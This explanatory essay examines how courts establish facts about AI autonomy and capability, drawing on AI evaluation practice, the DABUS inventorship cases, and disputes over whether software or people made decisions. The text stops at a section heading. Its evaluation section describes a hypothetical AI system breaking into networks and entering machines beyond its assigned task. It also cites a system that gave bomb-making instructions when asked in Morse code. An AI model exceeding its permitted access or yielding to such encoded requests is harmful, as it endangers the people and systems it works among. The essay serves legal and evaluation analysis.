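# How courts and tribunals establish facts about an AI system's autonomy and capability

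## How courts find facts, and what evaluators measure

Courts, regulators and other tribunals have to establish facts about an artificial intelligence (AI) system whenever a dispute turns on what the system did, what it can do, or how far it acted without a person. For example, an applicant may tell a patent office that a machine made the invention, or a traveller may suspect that software, not the immigration officer, refused the visa. Buyers complain that a product does less than the seller promised, and governments allege that a system is dangerous. Two bodies of practice bear on all of these disputes: the law of procedure and evidence, which sets who must prove what and to what standard, and AI evaluation, a young technical field that uses structured tests to learn what a system can do or tends to do.

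In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer blames an AI system for a break-in to its computer network and sues the developer. Much of the manufacturer's case rests on the claim that the system can break into a corporate network without a person's help.

### From complaint to appeal

In a US federal court, the manufacturer starts by filing a complaint that sets out its allegations, which it need not prove yet. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reprinted in the University of Iowa's *Title III. Pleadings and Motions (Rules 7-16)*, require a short and plain statement of the claim. The lawyer who signs the complaint may include allegations that will probably have supporting evidence only after discovery, when each side can demand evidence the other holds, as long as the complaint identifies those allegations.

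The developer can respond with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the law gives no remedy even if everything in the complaint happened. The judge decides the motion by assuming that the pleaded facts are true, but does not assume the same of bare conclusions. The Supreme Court held in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) that the facts must make liability plausible, which means more than "a sheer possibility" but does not mean probable (the *Iqbal Part IV.A casebook supplement* reproduces the passage). The manufacturer's one-sentence claim might therefore fail on its own but pass if the complaint added particulars, such as the times of the intrusion or the developer's own published test results. *Notice Pleading's Quiet Return* (2025) describes the Court taking the same approach in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), where the association won unanimously on allegations that the justices accepted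 for the purpose of the ruling. A judge who lets the manufacturer's case continue may likewise write several pages on how the system got into the network that only restate the complaint's allegations.

If the motion fails, the developer must answer the complaint, and it can concede the claim in its answer. Under Rule 8, a defendant admits any allegation it does not deny, except the amount of damages. A developer that advertises its system's abilities may not want to deny them, and may prefer to dispute who was responsible. A defendant that ignores the suit can lose by default. Rule 55, in the University of Iowa's *Title VII. Judgment (Rules 54-63)*, lets the judge decide whether to hold a hearing on the truth of an allegation before entering a default judgment.

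Real testing of an AI system could begin in discovery. The scope of discovery is formally broad, covering anything relevant and not privileged, in proportion to the needs of the case, with the parties' "relative access to relevant information" among the factors. But the same rules, in the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, also allow facts to be established without anyone examining the system. Either side can send the other a written request to admit a fact, and thirty days' silence counts as an admission, which is conclusive only in that lawsuit. If the developer disobeys an order to hand over evidence, the judge may penalize it by directing that the disputed fact be treated as established.

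Many cases end at about this point. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) reviews disputes over AI and older automated tools and describes a "Catch-22" in which the party asking for access cannot justify the request without information that only access would give. It finds that many claims stall or settle before trial, and that settlement often followed when judges compelled disclosure and clear flaws came to light. Evidence that would have tested a claim in open court may therefore lead the parties to settle instead. The review looked for recurring arguments and does not give a settlement rate, but the pattern is plausible because a defendant with a damaging test result has good reason to settle before a judge includes it in a ruling.

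Suppose the manufacturer and the developer continue the lawsuit. Each hires an expert, whose report must give every opinion, the reasons for it and the data considered. The judge checks that the expert's methods are reliable before a jury hears the testimony. If the judge excludes the manufacturer's only expert, the manufacturer may have no proof of what the system can do. It would then lose without the court having found anything about the system. Either side may also ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on the ground that no material fact is in genuine dispute. If a party doesn't properly contest a fact, the judge may treat it as undisputed, either for that motion only or for the rest of the case.

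Trial is the only stage at which witnesses are cross-examined about the system before someone who must decide whom to believe. Even then, readers may learn little about the claim from the outcome. A jury can return a general verdict, which names the winner without giving reasons, so a reader cannot tell whether the jurors thought the system broke in unaided or thought the developer was careless on some other ground. A judge sitting without a jury must state findings. According to EDRM's *Rule 52*, an appeal court must accept those findings unless they are "clearly erroneous"; it reads the record and runs no new test. The same rule requires findings when a judge grants or refuses a temporary injunction, but not when the judge rules on a motion to dismiss or for summary judgment.

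A statement about an AI system in a judicial opinion may be an allegation the judge assumed to be true, a point nobody disputed, or a finding the judge made after the parties contested it. The wording is often the same in all three cases, so the reader has to check the stage of the proceedings to know which it is.

### Burdens and standards

The phrase "burden of proof" covers two duties. The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence on a point for the tribunal to consider it at all. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the tribunal by the end of the case, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence leaves the matter in doubt. In the network case, the manufacturer normally starts with both. If it produces records that trace the intrusion to the developer's system, for example, the developer has a practical need to respond with its own evidence, and the burden of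 production can shift back and forth in this way. The burden of persuasion usually stays with the party that started with it, unless a statute or a presumption moves it.

How convinced the tribunal must be depends on the kind of proceeding.

| Standard | Where it applies | What the tribunal asks |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | US motions to dismiss | If the pleaded facts are true, is it reasonable to infer liability? |
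| Likelihood of success | Interim relief, meaning a temporary order before the full hearing | On the evidence so far, will the applicant probably win? |
| Balance of probabilities (in the US, preponderance of the evidence) | Most civil trials | Is the fact more likely true than not? |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Some weightier US civil matters, such as committing a patient to hospital | Is the fact highly probable? |
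| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal trials | Does any reasonable doubt remain? |
| Deferential review | Challenges to a government agency's decision | Could a reasonable agency have decided this on the documents before it? |

To obtain interim relief, an applicant must show more than a likely win. The Fourth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, follows the Supreme Court's 2008 *Winter* decision in also requiring that the applicant will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours the applicant, and that the order serves the public interest. Judges decide these applications quickly and on thin evidence, and their orders are temporary. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025) reports the Court's holding that a party who obtains a preliminary injunction has not yet "prevailed" for the purpose of recovering legal fees, because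 the injunction makes no enduring change in the parties' legal relationship. If the manufacturer won an order switching the system off until trial, the judge's remarks about the system's abilities would be a forecast of what the trial might show.

A court that reviews a decision deferentially is even further from making its own finding of fact. Suppose a government agency, rather than the manufacturer, had concluded that the system can break into networks unaided and had restricted its sale. A court reviewing that decision would look mostly at the administrative record, the documents the agency acted on, and ask whether the conclusion was reasonable. The agency could win even if the judge privately doubted its conclusion. The federal rules exempt such cases from the automatic exchange of evidence that begins ordinary lawsuits.

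The plainest account of the ordinary civil standard of proof comes from *In re B (Children)*, a child-protection case decided in 2008 by the House of Lords, then the highest UK court. Lord Hoffmann explained that a disputed fact either happened or did not, and that "There is no room for a finding that it might have happened." If the party with the burden of proof leaves the court in doubt, the court treats the fact as not having happened. Family Law's *Standard of proof in care proceedings is balance of probabilities* (2008) quotes Baroness Hale's ruling in the same case that neither a grave allegation nor grave consequences should alter the standard. The judges added that only a proven past event can establish a likelihood of future harm. The following year, the UK Supreme Court called the standard settled law for care proceedings, in a decision summarised by The National Archives. These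 rulings concern children, but if a tribunal applied the same reasoning to software, it would give no weight to an unproven break-in when predicting future ones, however suspicious the incident looked.

### Who goes looking for the facts

In the procedure described so far, the parties choose which facts to dispute, gather the evidence, and hire and pay the experts, while the judge rules on what they bring. Courts in much of continental Europe divide the work differently. In a German or French civil case, the judge typically appoints the technical expert and frames the questions, and the expert reports to the court. In German criminal and administrative courts, the judge must also investigate the facts without waiting for the parties to raise them.

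This approach is attractive for disputes about AI systems because one neutral specialist could test the system once, on terms the court sets, and the quality of the test would not depend on either side's money. But if that specialist tests badly, there may be no rival result to expose the error, and the parties usually have much weaker rights to demand each other's documents than American litigants have. Judges who lead the inquiry do not test everything, and in German civil cases, too, a fact that the opponent does not contest needs no proof. The difference from American courts is one of degree, since American judges may appoint their own experts, though they seldom do, and may refer questions to a "master" whose findings become the court's own once the judge adopts them.

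### What an evaluation measures

To evaluate an AI system, testers first choose what to measure. They then write or collect tasks, decide what counts as success, fix the conditions (which version of the model, which tools, how many attempts), run the tasks and score the results. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. Testers observe only performance and have to infer competence from it.

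*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) makes the inference explicit by treating a capability as a hidden property of the system that predicts success across many tasks. The approach comes from educational testing, where the simplest model gives a test-taker an ability *a* and a question a difficulty *d*, and puts the chance of a correct answer at 1/(1 + e^−(*a*−*d*)). In this model, the chance of success always rises with ability. It is 50% when ability equals difficulty and about 88% when ability is two units higher.

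A propensity, or tendency, can cause failure when it is either too weak or too strong. For example, a system with too little caution may cause damage and one with too much may not finish the task, so each task has a range of suitable caution. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) supplies tasks labelled with such ranges for traits that earlier work had begun to measure, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. In most legal disputes, propensity simply means how often the system does something in ordinary use.

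The network case, with invented figures, shows how these measurements differ. Testers first remove the system's safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from doing things it is able to do. With hacking tools and careful instructions, it breaks into a practice network in 6 of 10 attempts, which is evidence of capability. In 4 of the 6 successes, a tester had to suggest the next step, so the system completed the whole job by itself only twice. That is evidence about autonomy, the extent to which it acts without a person directing or reviewing each step. Next, the testers read the records of 10,000 ordinary sessions in which customers asked for server repairs, and find 3 in which the system entered a machine nobody had asked it to touch. That is evidence of propensity. Last, they switch the safeguards back on and ask outright for a break-in 100 times, and the system refuses 97 times. The refusals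 measure the safeguards and are almost no evidence of what the system could do without them. Lawyers on opposing sides could each quote true figures from these tests and leave a jury with opposite impressions.

The first figure, 6 in 10, also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a system's best performance. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is a claim about a testing set-up. It cites 2024 work by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which better elicitation improved results on certain multi-step tasks far more than switching to another version of the model. Poor results may therefore reflect too little effort by the testers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that current tests could not rule out a given harmful capability. One of its examples is a system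 that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code. This was discovered only after release.

Good elicitation also does not eliminate the gap between test results and real-world performance. Hogan Lovells' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a law firm commentary named after the international scientific assessment it discusses, repeats that assessment's point that tests before release often fail to predict performance in real use. The commentary adds that agents, which carry out many steps with little oversight, can act in ways that are hard to reconstruct afterwards.

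### A final answer and a provisional estimate

The manufacturer needs the court to decide what happened on one night, but the testers can say only how often one version of a model succeeded on a practice network with certain tools and prompts. Even that rate is uncertain, because the model succeeded unaided in only 2 of 10 attempts, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 56%.

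The civil standard of "more likely than not" concerns how confident the judge or jury is in a fact, not how often a system succeeds. Even if a system succeeds only 20% of the time, two clean unaided successes could make anyone nearly certain that it can do the task under those conditions. A system that succeeds nine times in ten, meanwhile, may have had no part in this break-in. The evaluation supports one step in the manufacturer's argument, and the manufacturer still has to prove the others from logs, witnesses and any other surviving evidence of that night. By then the developer may have updated or withdrawn the model, as Cen and colleagues note, so experts may end up testing a successor.

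Evaluators expect to revise their answers when someone finds a better prompt, but a court's judgment is meant to last. Under Rule 60, a party that wants to reopen a judgment on newly discovered evidence must act within a year and show that it could not, with reasonable diligence, have found the evidence in time to seek a new trial. A court may also release a party from an order governing future conduct when applying it "prospectively is no longer equitable", and the one-year limit does not apply to such a request. A developer ordered to keep its system away from outside networks could therefore come back with a new version and new test results, but an award of damages for the original break-in would ordinarily stand.

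## Autonomy that was assumed and never proved: the inventor and author cases

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist in Missouri, has told patent and copyright offices around the world that his software creates things by itself. In 2018 and 2019 he filed patent applications in Britain, the United States, Australia, Germany and elsewhere, mainly for a food container with a fractal wall and a light beacon for emergencies. He named DABUS, an AI system he had built, as the inventor. In an application to the US Copyright Office, he named another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, as the author of a picture.

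Thaler told the patent offices that no person had contributed to the inventions at all, which is a stronger claim than that nobody directed each step. Five main rulings dealt with such claims between 2022 and 2025, and none of the five courts investigated whether they were true.

The courts didn't need to establish whether the machine had acted autonomously, because of how patents and copyrights arise. The right to a patent starts with the inventor, and anyone else who wants the patent must show how the right passed to them, as an employer can. Thaler argued that it passed to him because he owned the machine. If "inventor" in the statute means a human being, an application that names only a machine fails, whatever the machine did.

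### Taken as true in Washington and London

The Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, took this route in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). It held that the Patent Act's word "individual" means a human being, so it did not need to consider "metaphysical matters". The court acknowledged in a footnote that inventorship involves questions of fact, but added that the patent office "has not challenged Thaler's representations". The parties had agreed to argue the case on the administrative record, which included Thaler's own statement about how DABUS worked, a declaration he had submitted on its behalf and a document purporting to transfer its rights to him.

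The UK judges were more explicit that DABUS's autonomy was assumed. A British applicant has to name whoever he believes to be the inventor, and the patent office doesn't have the resources to check every statement. Thaler's attorney wrote that the invention was "entirely and solely conceived by DABUS". In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), the UK Supreme Court explained that the office could not question this assertion, and that whether DABUS really generated the inventions had "never been investigated". Lord Kitchin, who wrote the judgment, called DABUS's autonomy a "factual assumption". Even Lord Justice Birss, who had sided with Thaler in the Court of Appeal, relied only on Thaler's honest belief that DABUS was the inventor.

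The judgment's wording can blur the difference between facts the court assumed and facts it found after a contest. Lord Kitchin explained that he would describe DABUS as having "created" or "generated" technical advances, and would keep "devise" and "invent" for the legal question. His later statement that DABUS "did not devise any relevant invention" is therefore a legal conclusion, although it sounds like a finding that Thaler's account was false. The court still assumed that DABUS had generated the container.

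### Agreed in Australia

Thaler won his first court case in Australia, where a single judge, Justice Beach, held in 2021 that an AI system can be an inventor. The Commissioner of Patents appealed. In *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022), the Federal Court of Australia set out six facts agreed by both sides, including that the alleged invention was the output of DABUS, that Thaler owned the computer and the copyright in the source code and paid the running costs, and that he was not the inventor.

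These agreed facts are narrower than Thaler's claim on his application that an AI had "autonomously generated" the invention. They don't rule out human direction, since "the output of DABUS" could equally describe a result that someone had spent several months guiding the system to produce.

Justice Beach went well beyond the list. He wrote several pages on neural networks, almost none of which was in evidence, and accepted for the purposes of the case Thaler's technical description of DABUS, which was not in evidence either. The Commissioner challenged both this and his reading of the Patents Act on appeal. The five appeal judges agreed with her about the Act and therefore did not rule on the complaint about evidence. They noted that whether someone is an inventor is a question of law, and that whether this application had a human inventor "has not been explored in this litigation and remains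 undecided".

Just before that passage, however, the same judges wrote that the agreed facts, which the Commissioner had conceded for one lawsuit, made it somewhat urgent to consider how patent law should treat AI.

### A general remark in Germany

Of the five courts, only Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, said anything about autonomy that did not come from Thaler. In *DABUS* (2024), it also required a human inventor, but it had to consider whether an applicant can reasonably be expected to name one when an AI system did most of the work. It held that the applicant can, because a person qualifies if their contribution significantly influenced the overall result, and such contributions can still be identified. According to the court, no system known to science searches for technical solutions "without any human preparation or influence".

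For this the court cited articles in legal journals and a 2019 study of AI inventorship by Noam Shemtov, but no evidence about DABUS. It listed several things a person might contribute (owning the system, programming it, choosing its training data, starting the search, picking from the results) and declined to decide which would be enough.

Some law firms have read too much into the remark. Norton Rose Fulbright reads the court as having emphasised that every AI-generated invention involves some human contribution, which need not be "substantial", although the court excluded contributions that had no influence on the overall success. "Preparation" is also a very low bar, since somebody must build a system and switch it on even if it then works for a month unsupervised. The remark counts against Thaler's claim of no human contribution at all, but it is little help in judging autonomy in the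 sense that matters to someone evaluating an AI system. It also describes the state of knowledge in 2024, based on writing from 2019 to 2023, so a later court would have to reconsider the question.

The German court let Thaler use a fallback wording that named him as the inventor who had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. The German patent office does not check whether such a statement is correct. Thaler could therefore proceed in Germany as the inventor of a fractal container, while in the parallel British case he insisted that he was not the inventor. Lord Kitchin said the British result "might well have been different" if Thaler had claimed to be an inventor who used DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool. Thaler would not have needed new evidence about DABUS to make that claim.

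### The picture and the argument that came too late

The copyright case went much the same way. On his form, Thaler described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine". After the Copyright Office refused to register the picture because no human had made it, he confirmed that it "lacks traditional human authorship". The Office's Review Board, its last level of internal appeal, relied on that representation.

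Thaler, who had previously denied that a person steered the system, then sued and argued for the first time that he had "provided instructions and directed his AI". The trial judge held that he had waived this argument by not raising it with the Copyright Office. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit held that he had not properly challenged the waiver, so it did not consider the argument. The judges wrote that because he had listed the machine as the sole author, disagreements about how much AI contributes to a person's work were "neither here nor there". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*), which left the ruling in place without adding anything about the facts.

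Readers can easily miss how little the court decided. The D.C. Circuit states flatly in the introduction to its opinion that the Creativity Machine "made a picture". The legal website Justia goes further in its summary above the opinion, saying that the system "autonomously generated an artwork" without mentioning that this was Thaler's account.

The rule may also make future applications less informative about what the AI did. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* predicts that the rule will have little practical effect, because it amounts to nominally treating the person who made or used the AI as the author. Thaler had a reason to play up the machine's role because he wanted a test case, but applicants who want protection now have a reason to play it down.

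### Are the rulings evidence that AI can invent?

Someone might cite these cases as proof that an AI system was inventing without help by 2018. The argument would run roughly as follows:

1. If a court finds a fact after the parties have contested it, that is good evidence that the fact is true.
2. Courts in several countries found that DABUS generated its inventions with no human contribution.
3. So there is good evidence that DABUS did.

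The general point about contested findings is reasonable, but the argument fails because no court made the finding that step 2 describes. If Thaler had secretly sketched the container himself and told the patent offices exactly what he did tell them, the American, British and Australian rulings would have been the same. The rulings were equally likely whether or not DABUS acted autonomously, so they should not change anyone's estimate of its autonomy.

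The patent offices' failure to dispute DABUS's autonomy is weak evidence that the system was autonomous. In many lawsuits such silence would be informative, because litigants don't usually concede what they could easily refute. But this concession helped the offices, since on their reading of the law an applicant who denies that any human invented the thing has defeated his own application. Thaler kept to his account even though it lost him the patents, but that is weak evidence too. The UK Supreme Court noted that he and his collaborators were bringing test cases to establish that AI systems can make inventions, and for that they needed DABUS's autonomy on the record.

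The rulings are also poor evidence that machines *cannot* invent. The Federal Circuit supported its reading of the statute by citing its own earlier decisions that companies and states cannot be inventors, but those decisions did not examine how corporate laboratories work. The D.C. Circuit did write that "Machines lack minds and do not intend anything", but it cited no evidence for this and included it in a list of reasons for reading "author" in the Copyright Act as a human being. The Federal Circuit was more careful about whether an AI system can form beliefs. It declined to decide the question and said only that nothing in its record showed that one can.

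### What a real inquiry would have asked

Commentators doubted Thaler's claim. Patentology's *DABUS Exited with Fatal Exception* (2022), a post on an Australian patent blog, calls DABUS the "(alleged) 'AI inventor'". Expert opinion from 1978 also counts against him. A commission that Congress had set up to study copyright and computers reported that year that a computer, like a camera or a typewriter, is "an inert instrument" that works only when a human activates it. The D.C. Circuit quoted the commission as a guide to what Congress had in mind in 1976, but the report is weak evidence about later software, which the commissioners had never seen.

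A more useful criticism applies the German court's list of possible human contributions to Thaler's own account of DABUS. In that account, as Justice Beach reproduced it, the system forms chains of associated memories and strengthens those that connect to what Thaler calls "hot button" networks, which hold memories of important consequences. The resulting ideas are partly readable as "pidgin language". The account leaves open who chose the memories of important consequences, who noticed that one output among others might make a good food container, and who turned the pidgin into patent claims.

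Thaler told the US patent office that any skilled person could have taken DABUS's output and put the ideas into practice. He may be right, but to check, a tribunal would want the raw output, a count of the outputs he discarded, and a record of what he fed into the system and when. Ideally, an independent expert would also run DABUS again and examine the output. If DABUS produced hundreds of fragments and Thaler recognised the one good idea among them, most people would say he had contributed something important, even if he did not intervene while the system was running.

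### When the human share decides the case

The division of work between person and machine does matter when an applicant names a human author, much as it does when a traveller disputes whether an officer or a program refused a visa. Under the Copyright Office's 2023 guidance, whether such a work can be registered depends largely on how the tool works and what the person did with it. According to Mills, when the Office considered *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with AI-generated images, it protected the text and the arrangement, which a person had chosen, but refused to protect the images.

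*Allen v. Perlmutter* is a harder case. Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He said he entered revisions and prompts "at least 624 times", according to the Copyright Office's Review Board (quoted in Reed Smith, 2025). He then edited the result. The Office refused to register the picture, and Allen sued in September 2024.

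In Allen's case, the applicant plays down the machine's role and the government stresses it, the reverse of Thaler's cases. Allen compares Midjourney to a camera, according to Mondaq. The Copyright Office replied in January 2026 that he was claiming creative expression that Midjourney had produced, as Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reports. The Office also wants any claim to be clearly limited to the person's own contributions, according to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* (2026). McBrayer, a law firm, expected a decision in the second or third quarter of 2026, and the case was still open on 7 July, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) appeared.

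Even in Allen's case, the court may not need to learn much about the AI system. Allen supplied the figure of 624 prompts, and the parties mainly dispute what that many prompts amount to in law. Both sides have asked for summary judgment, so neither thinks a trial is necessary.

To help with the factual part, someone could run Allen's final prompt a hundred times in the same version of Midjourney and compare the pictures. If the composition, figures and lighting changed completely between runs, that prompt alone controlled little of what the judges at the fair admired. If the pictures came out much alike, Allen's comparison with a camera would be more convincing. The experiment would not capture the choices he made between prompts, which may be his best argument. For those, the court would need his session history, including the images he rejected.

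## Deciding whether a person or the system made the decision

When software recommends refusing a loan, closing a driver's account or ending a patient's care, the organisation using it usually wants to show that an employee made the decision. Lawyers call this the "human in the loop" defence.

Whether the defence is true depends partly on causation, meaning whether the outcome would have been different if the software had recommended the opposite. It also depends on review, meaning whether the employee looked closely enough to notice a bad recommendation and was free to reject it. Software can influence a decision even when a person reviews it carefully. For example, a loan officer may read every file with care and still lean towards refusal because a red risk score sits at the top of the page. The legal tests address different parts of these two questions, and a claimant can meet some of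 them without proving much about either causation or review.

### Decisions "based solely" on software in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Verfassungsblog (2023) lists three conditions: there is a decision about an individual, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects or affects the person significantly. A company can't avoid Article 22 by adding a nominal reviewer. European regulators' guidelines require oversight that is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", as quoted in the Dutch data protection authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (AP, 2025).

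SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies banks with scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. It did not itself refuse anyone a loan. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that producing the score was still an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, in the wording Michalsons reproduces. The decision can therefore occur when the score is produced, and a bank employee's signature on the refusal makes no difference if the bank nearly always follows the score.

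The evidence that banks did follow the scores was thin. The EU court relied on the German court that had referred the case, which stated that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The EU court was answering a question of law and heard no evidence about how banks behave. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* describes people at banks as following the scores for almost all credit decisions, but the German court's statement covers only low scores, and banks might often turn down applicants with good ones.

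Even a refusal rate near 100% wouldn't prove that the score caused the refusals, because a bank that sees the same unpaid debts as SCHUFA might refuse the same people without any score. A better test would compare applicants who scored just below a bank's cut-off with those who scored just above it, since the two groups should be otherwise nearly identical. If the bank refused 95% of the first group and 20% of the second, the score would have caused most of the refusals in the first group.

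The Dutch courts looked more directly at human review. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It said that software had flagged the drivers and that members of a specialist team had then investigated. The Amsterdam district court accepted this account. According to the law firm De Clercq, Uber said that closing an account required a unanimous decision by two employees, and the court relied on that explanation to find that there had been "meaningful human intervention".

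In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a similar explanation and ruled against Uber for three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those three drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that Uber gave no examples or figures for cases in which its Kraków team had spoken to a driver before deciding. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber stated, without contradiction, that it had interviewed him in person.

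Both sides contested the issue before the appeal court, but the court found mainly that Uber had failed to prove its account. It did not establish that nobody in Kraków had opened the files. The interview is also only moderately good evidence of review, since an employee can listen to a driver and then do what the software recommended.

In a companion ruling on the ride-hailing company Ola, the same court dealt with earlier steps in the process. WageIndicator records that drivers wanted information about a fraud probability score, an "earning profile" and the allocation of journeys. It is less plausible for a company to argue that a person was involved in decisions like these, because it could hardly pay someone to consider each journey before a driver receives it. WIE International makes a related allegation in a 2026 collective claim challenging Uber's automated setting of drivers' pay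 and its allocation of rides.

The largest penalty so far came in August 2026, when the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The French regulator CNIL, which passed on the original complaint, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in two groups of cases: temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and temporary or permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. Uber plans to appeal, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The factual dispute may be fairly narrow. In the extracts that BHRRC reproduces, Uber said its fraud suspensions were usually brief and denied ever automating a permanent deactivation, whereas the authority found that it had automated them for some drivers with low ratings. Account records from 2018 to 2022, the period at issue, should show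 who is right.

### The software vendor as the employer's agent

In the United States, Derek Mobley and other jobseekers are suing Workday, whose software many employers use to handle applications. They allege that its AI features discriminated against them by race, age and disability. Workday was not their prospective employer, so they had to explain why discrimination law applies to it. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin accepted that Workday could be the employers' "agent", because the employers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting candidates and advancing others.

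Delegation concerns how work is divided, and it doesn't require the software to act alone. Mobley alleged that he received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The judge considered this a reason to infer automation. That inference is sensible at the pleading stage but weak at trial, where Workday could show that the employer had set a simple rule, such as rejecting applicants without a degree, that any web form could apply.

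After a ruling in June 2026, Workday also had to face claims under California law (*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, Claims Journal, 2026). By September the plaintiffs were seeking to sue on behalf of classes of applicants (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, 2026). In its reply of 10 November, Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argued that recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court could judge agency only one job at a time (*Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, Bot Mutiny, 2026).

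Some of this is persuasive, because more than 11,500 organisations use the software and each one switches on and configures the three disputed features for itself. One employer might let recruiters see every applicant with a score beside the name, while another might never open the bottom half of the list. The same software would have much more influence at the second employer.

Workday also disputes causation, saying that the plaintiffs' own declarations describe the same outcomes (rejection or silence) at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. One would expect this whether or not the features had an effect, because most job applications fail and people who join such a lawsuit report their failures. It would be more useful to check whether older applicants' chances fell relative to younger applicants' after employers enabled a feature. That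 may be difficult because, according to Workday, the data exchanged in discovery does not include age.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. They belong in it only if the AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, and Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. The judge will hear Workday's arguments on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet determined what the software did to anyone's application.

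### The insurer's guide for doctors

*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. The families of elderly patients allege that UnitedHealth used it to override doctors and cut off care. The insurer replies that the tool only guided the doctors who made the decisions. Cen and colleagues point out that this reply helped the families in one respect, because the insurer had promised in its policies that doctors would make such decisions. If the doctors in practice only signed off on the tool's output, the insurer may have broken its contract, regardless of how well the tool worked.

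In 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let the contract claims proceed, without finding that nH Predict had decided anything.

In the families' complaint, 90% is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, either by the insurer itself or by a federal administrative judge. Reports on the case often call this figure the tool's error rate, and Cen and colleagues repeat it from public reporting and treat it as making the "guide" argument less believable. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, there would be about 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would have re-examined the other 99,800. On those numbers alone, the share of wrong denials could be anything from 0.18% to nearly 100%.

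The appealed cases are unlikely to be typical, since patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal, though some will have been too ill to try. A reversal also doesn't prove that the original decision was wrong on the information then available, because the patient may have sent in new medical records. And a reversal overturns the insurer's denial, not the estimate that nH Predict produced. To measure the tool's error, one would compare its estimates with the care that a representative sample of patients turned out to need.

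The figure is even weaker evidence of who decided, because a careless doctor working alone could also lose nine appeals out of ten. It would help the families more to show that the doctors' decisions matched the tool's estimates even when the medical notes clearly contradicted them.

### A mere interface, or individual discretion

Canadian immigration officers use a program called Chinook, which displays details from visa applications in rows, like a spreadsheet. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), the government described it as a way to view information. Officers could also use it to choose from a menu of standard reasons for refusal. The Federal Court accepted that the officer's reasoning was, in Cen and colleagues' summary, "unfettered", meaning that the software had not restricted it. The court gave Mehrara no access to the officer's working notes, which it considered irrelevant. The spreadsheets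 no longer existed, because the immigration department deleted them daily.

The government's description of Chinook may be accurate and still leave out how the display affects the officer reading it. An officer who sees one truncated row may never learn that page 30 of the application answers her concern. Mehrara's lawyer made this argument, and in a related case, *Jahanian v. Canada*, she added one about the menu. An officer who doubts an applicant's honesty must raise the concern with the applicant, but an officer who finds the evidence insufficient can simply refuse. According to the lawyer, doubts about honesty were disappearing from the wording of refusals as the standard reasons spread. If she is right, the software was changing which procedure applicants received, even with an officer making every decision. Counting refusal reasons before and after Chinook was introduced would be a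 reasonable first check, although officers' instructions may also have changed over that period.

*Huskey v. State Farm* shows why a company might stress its employees' discretion even when nobody claims that software acted alone. Two Black homeowners allege that the insurer scrutinised Black customers' claims more heavily. The complaint cites a 2021 survey in which Black policyholders were 39% more likely to have to submit extra paperwork. Under the Fair Housing Act, the homeowners can rely on a policy's unequal effects without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. To sue on behalf of a class, however, they need a question common to all its members. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court held that local managers' individual discretion does not provide a common question.

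State Farm admitted to using almost two dozen automated or rule-based tools to route claims and spot possible fraud, but argued that employees handled each claim individually. If the company is right, the homeowners must sue one by one, which few people can afford. The survey can't settle this, because biased adjusters and biased software would produce the same gap. Routing records might help if they showed that the tools had sent Black customers' claims for extra checks before any adjuster saw them.

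### When the operator points at the software

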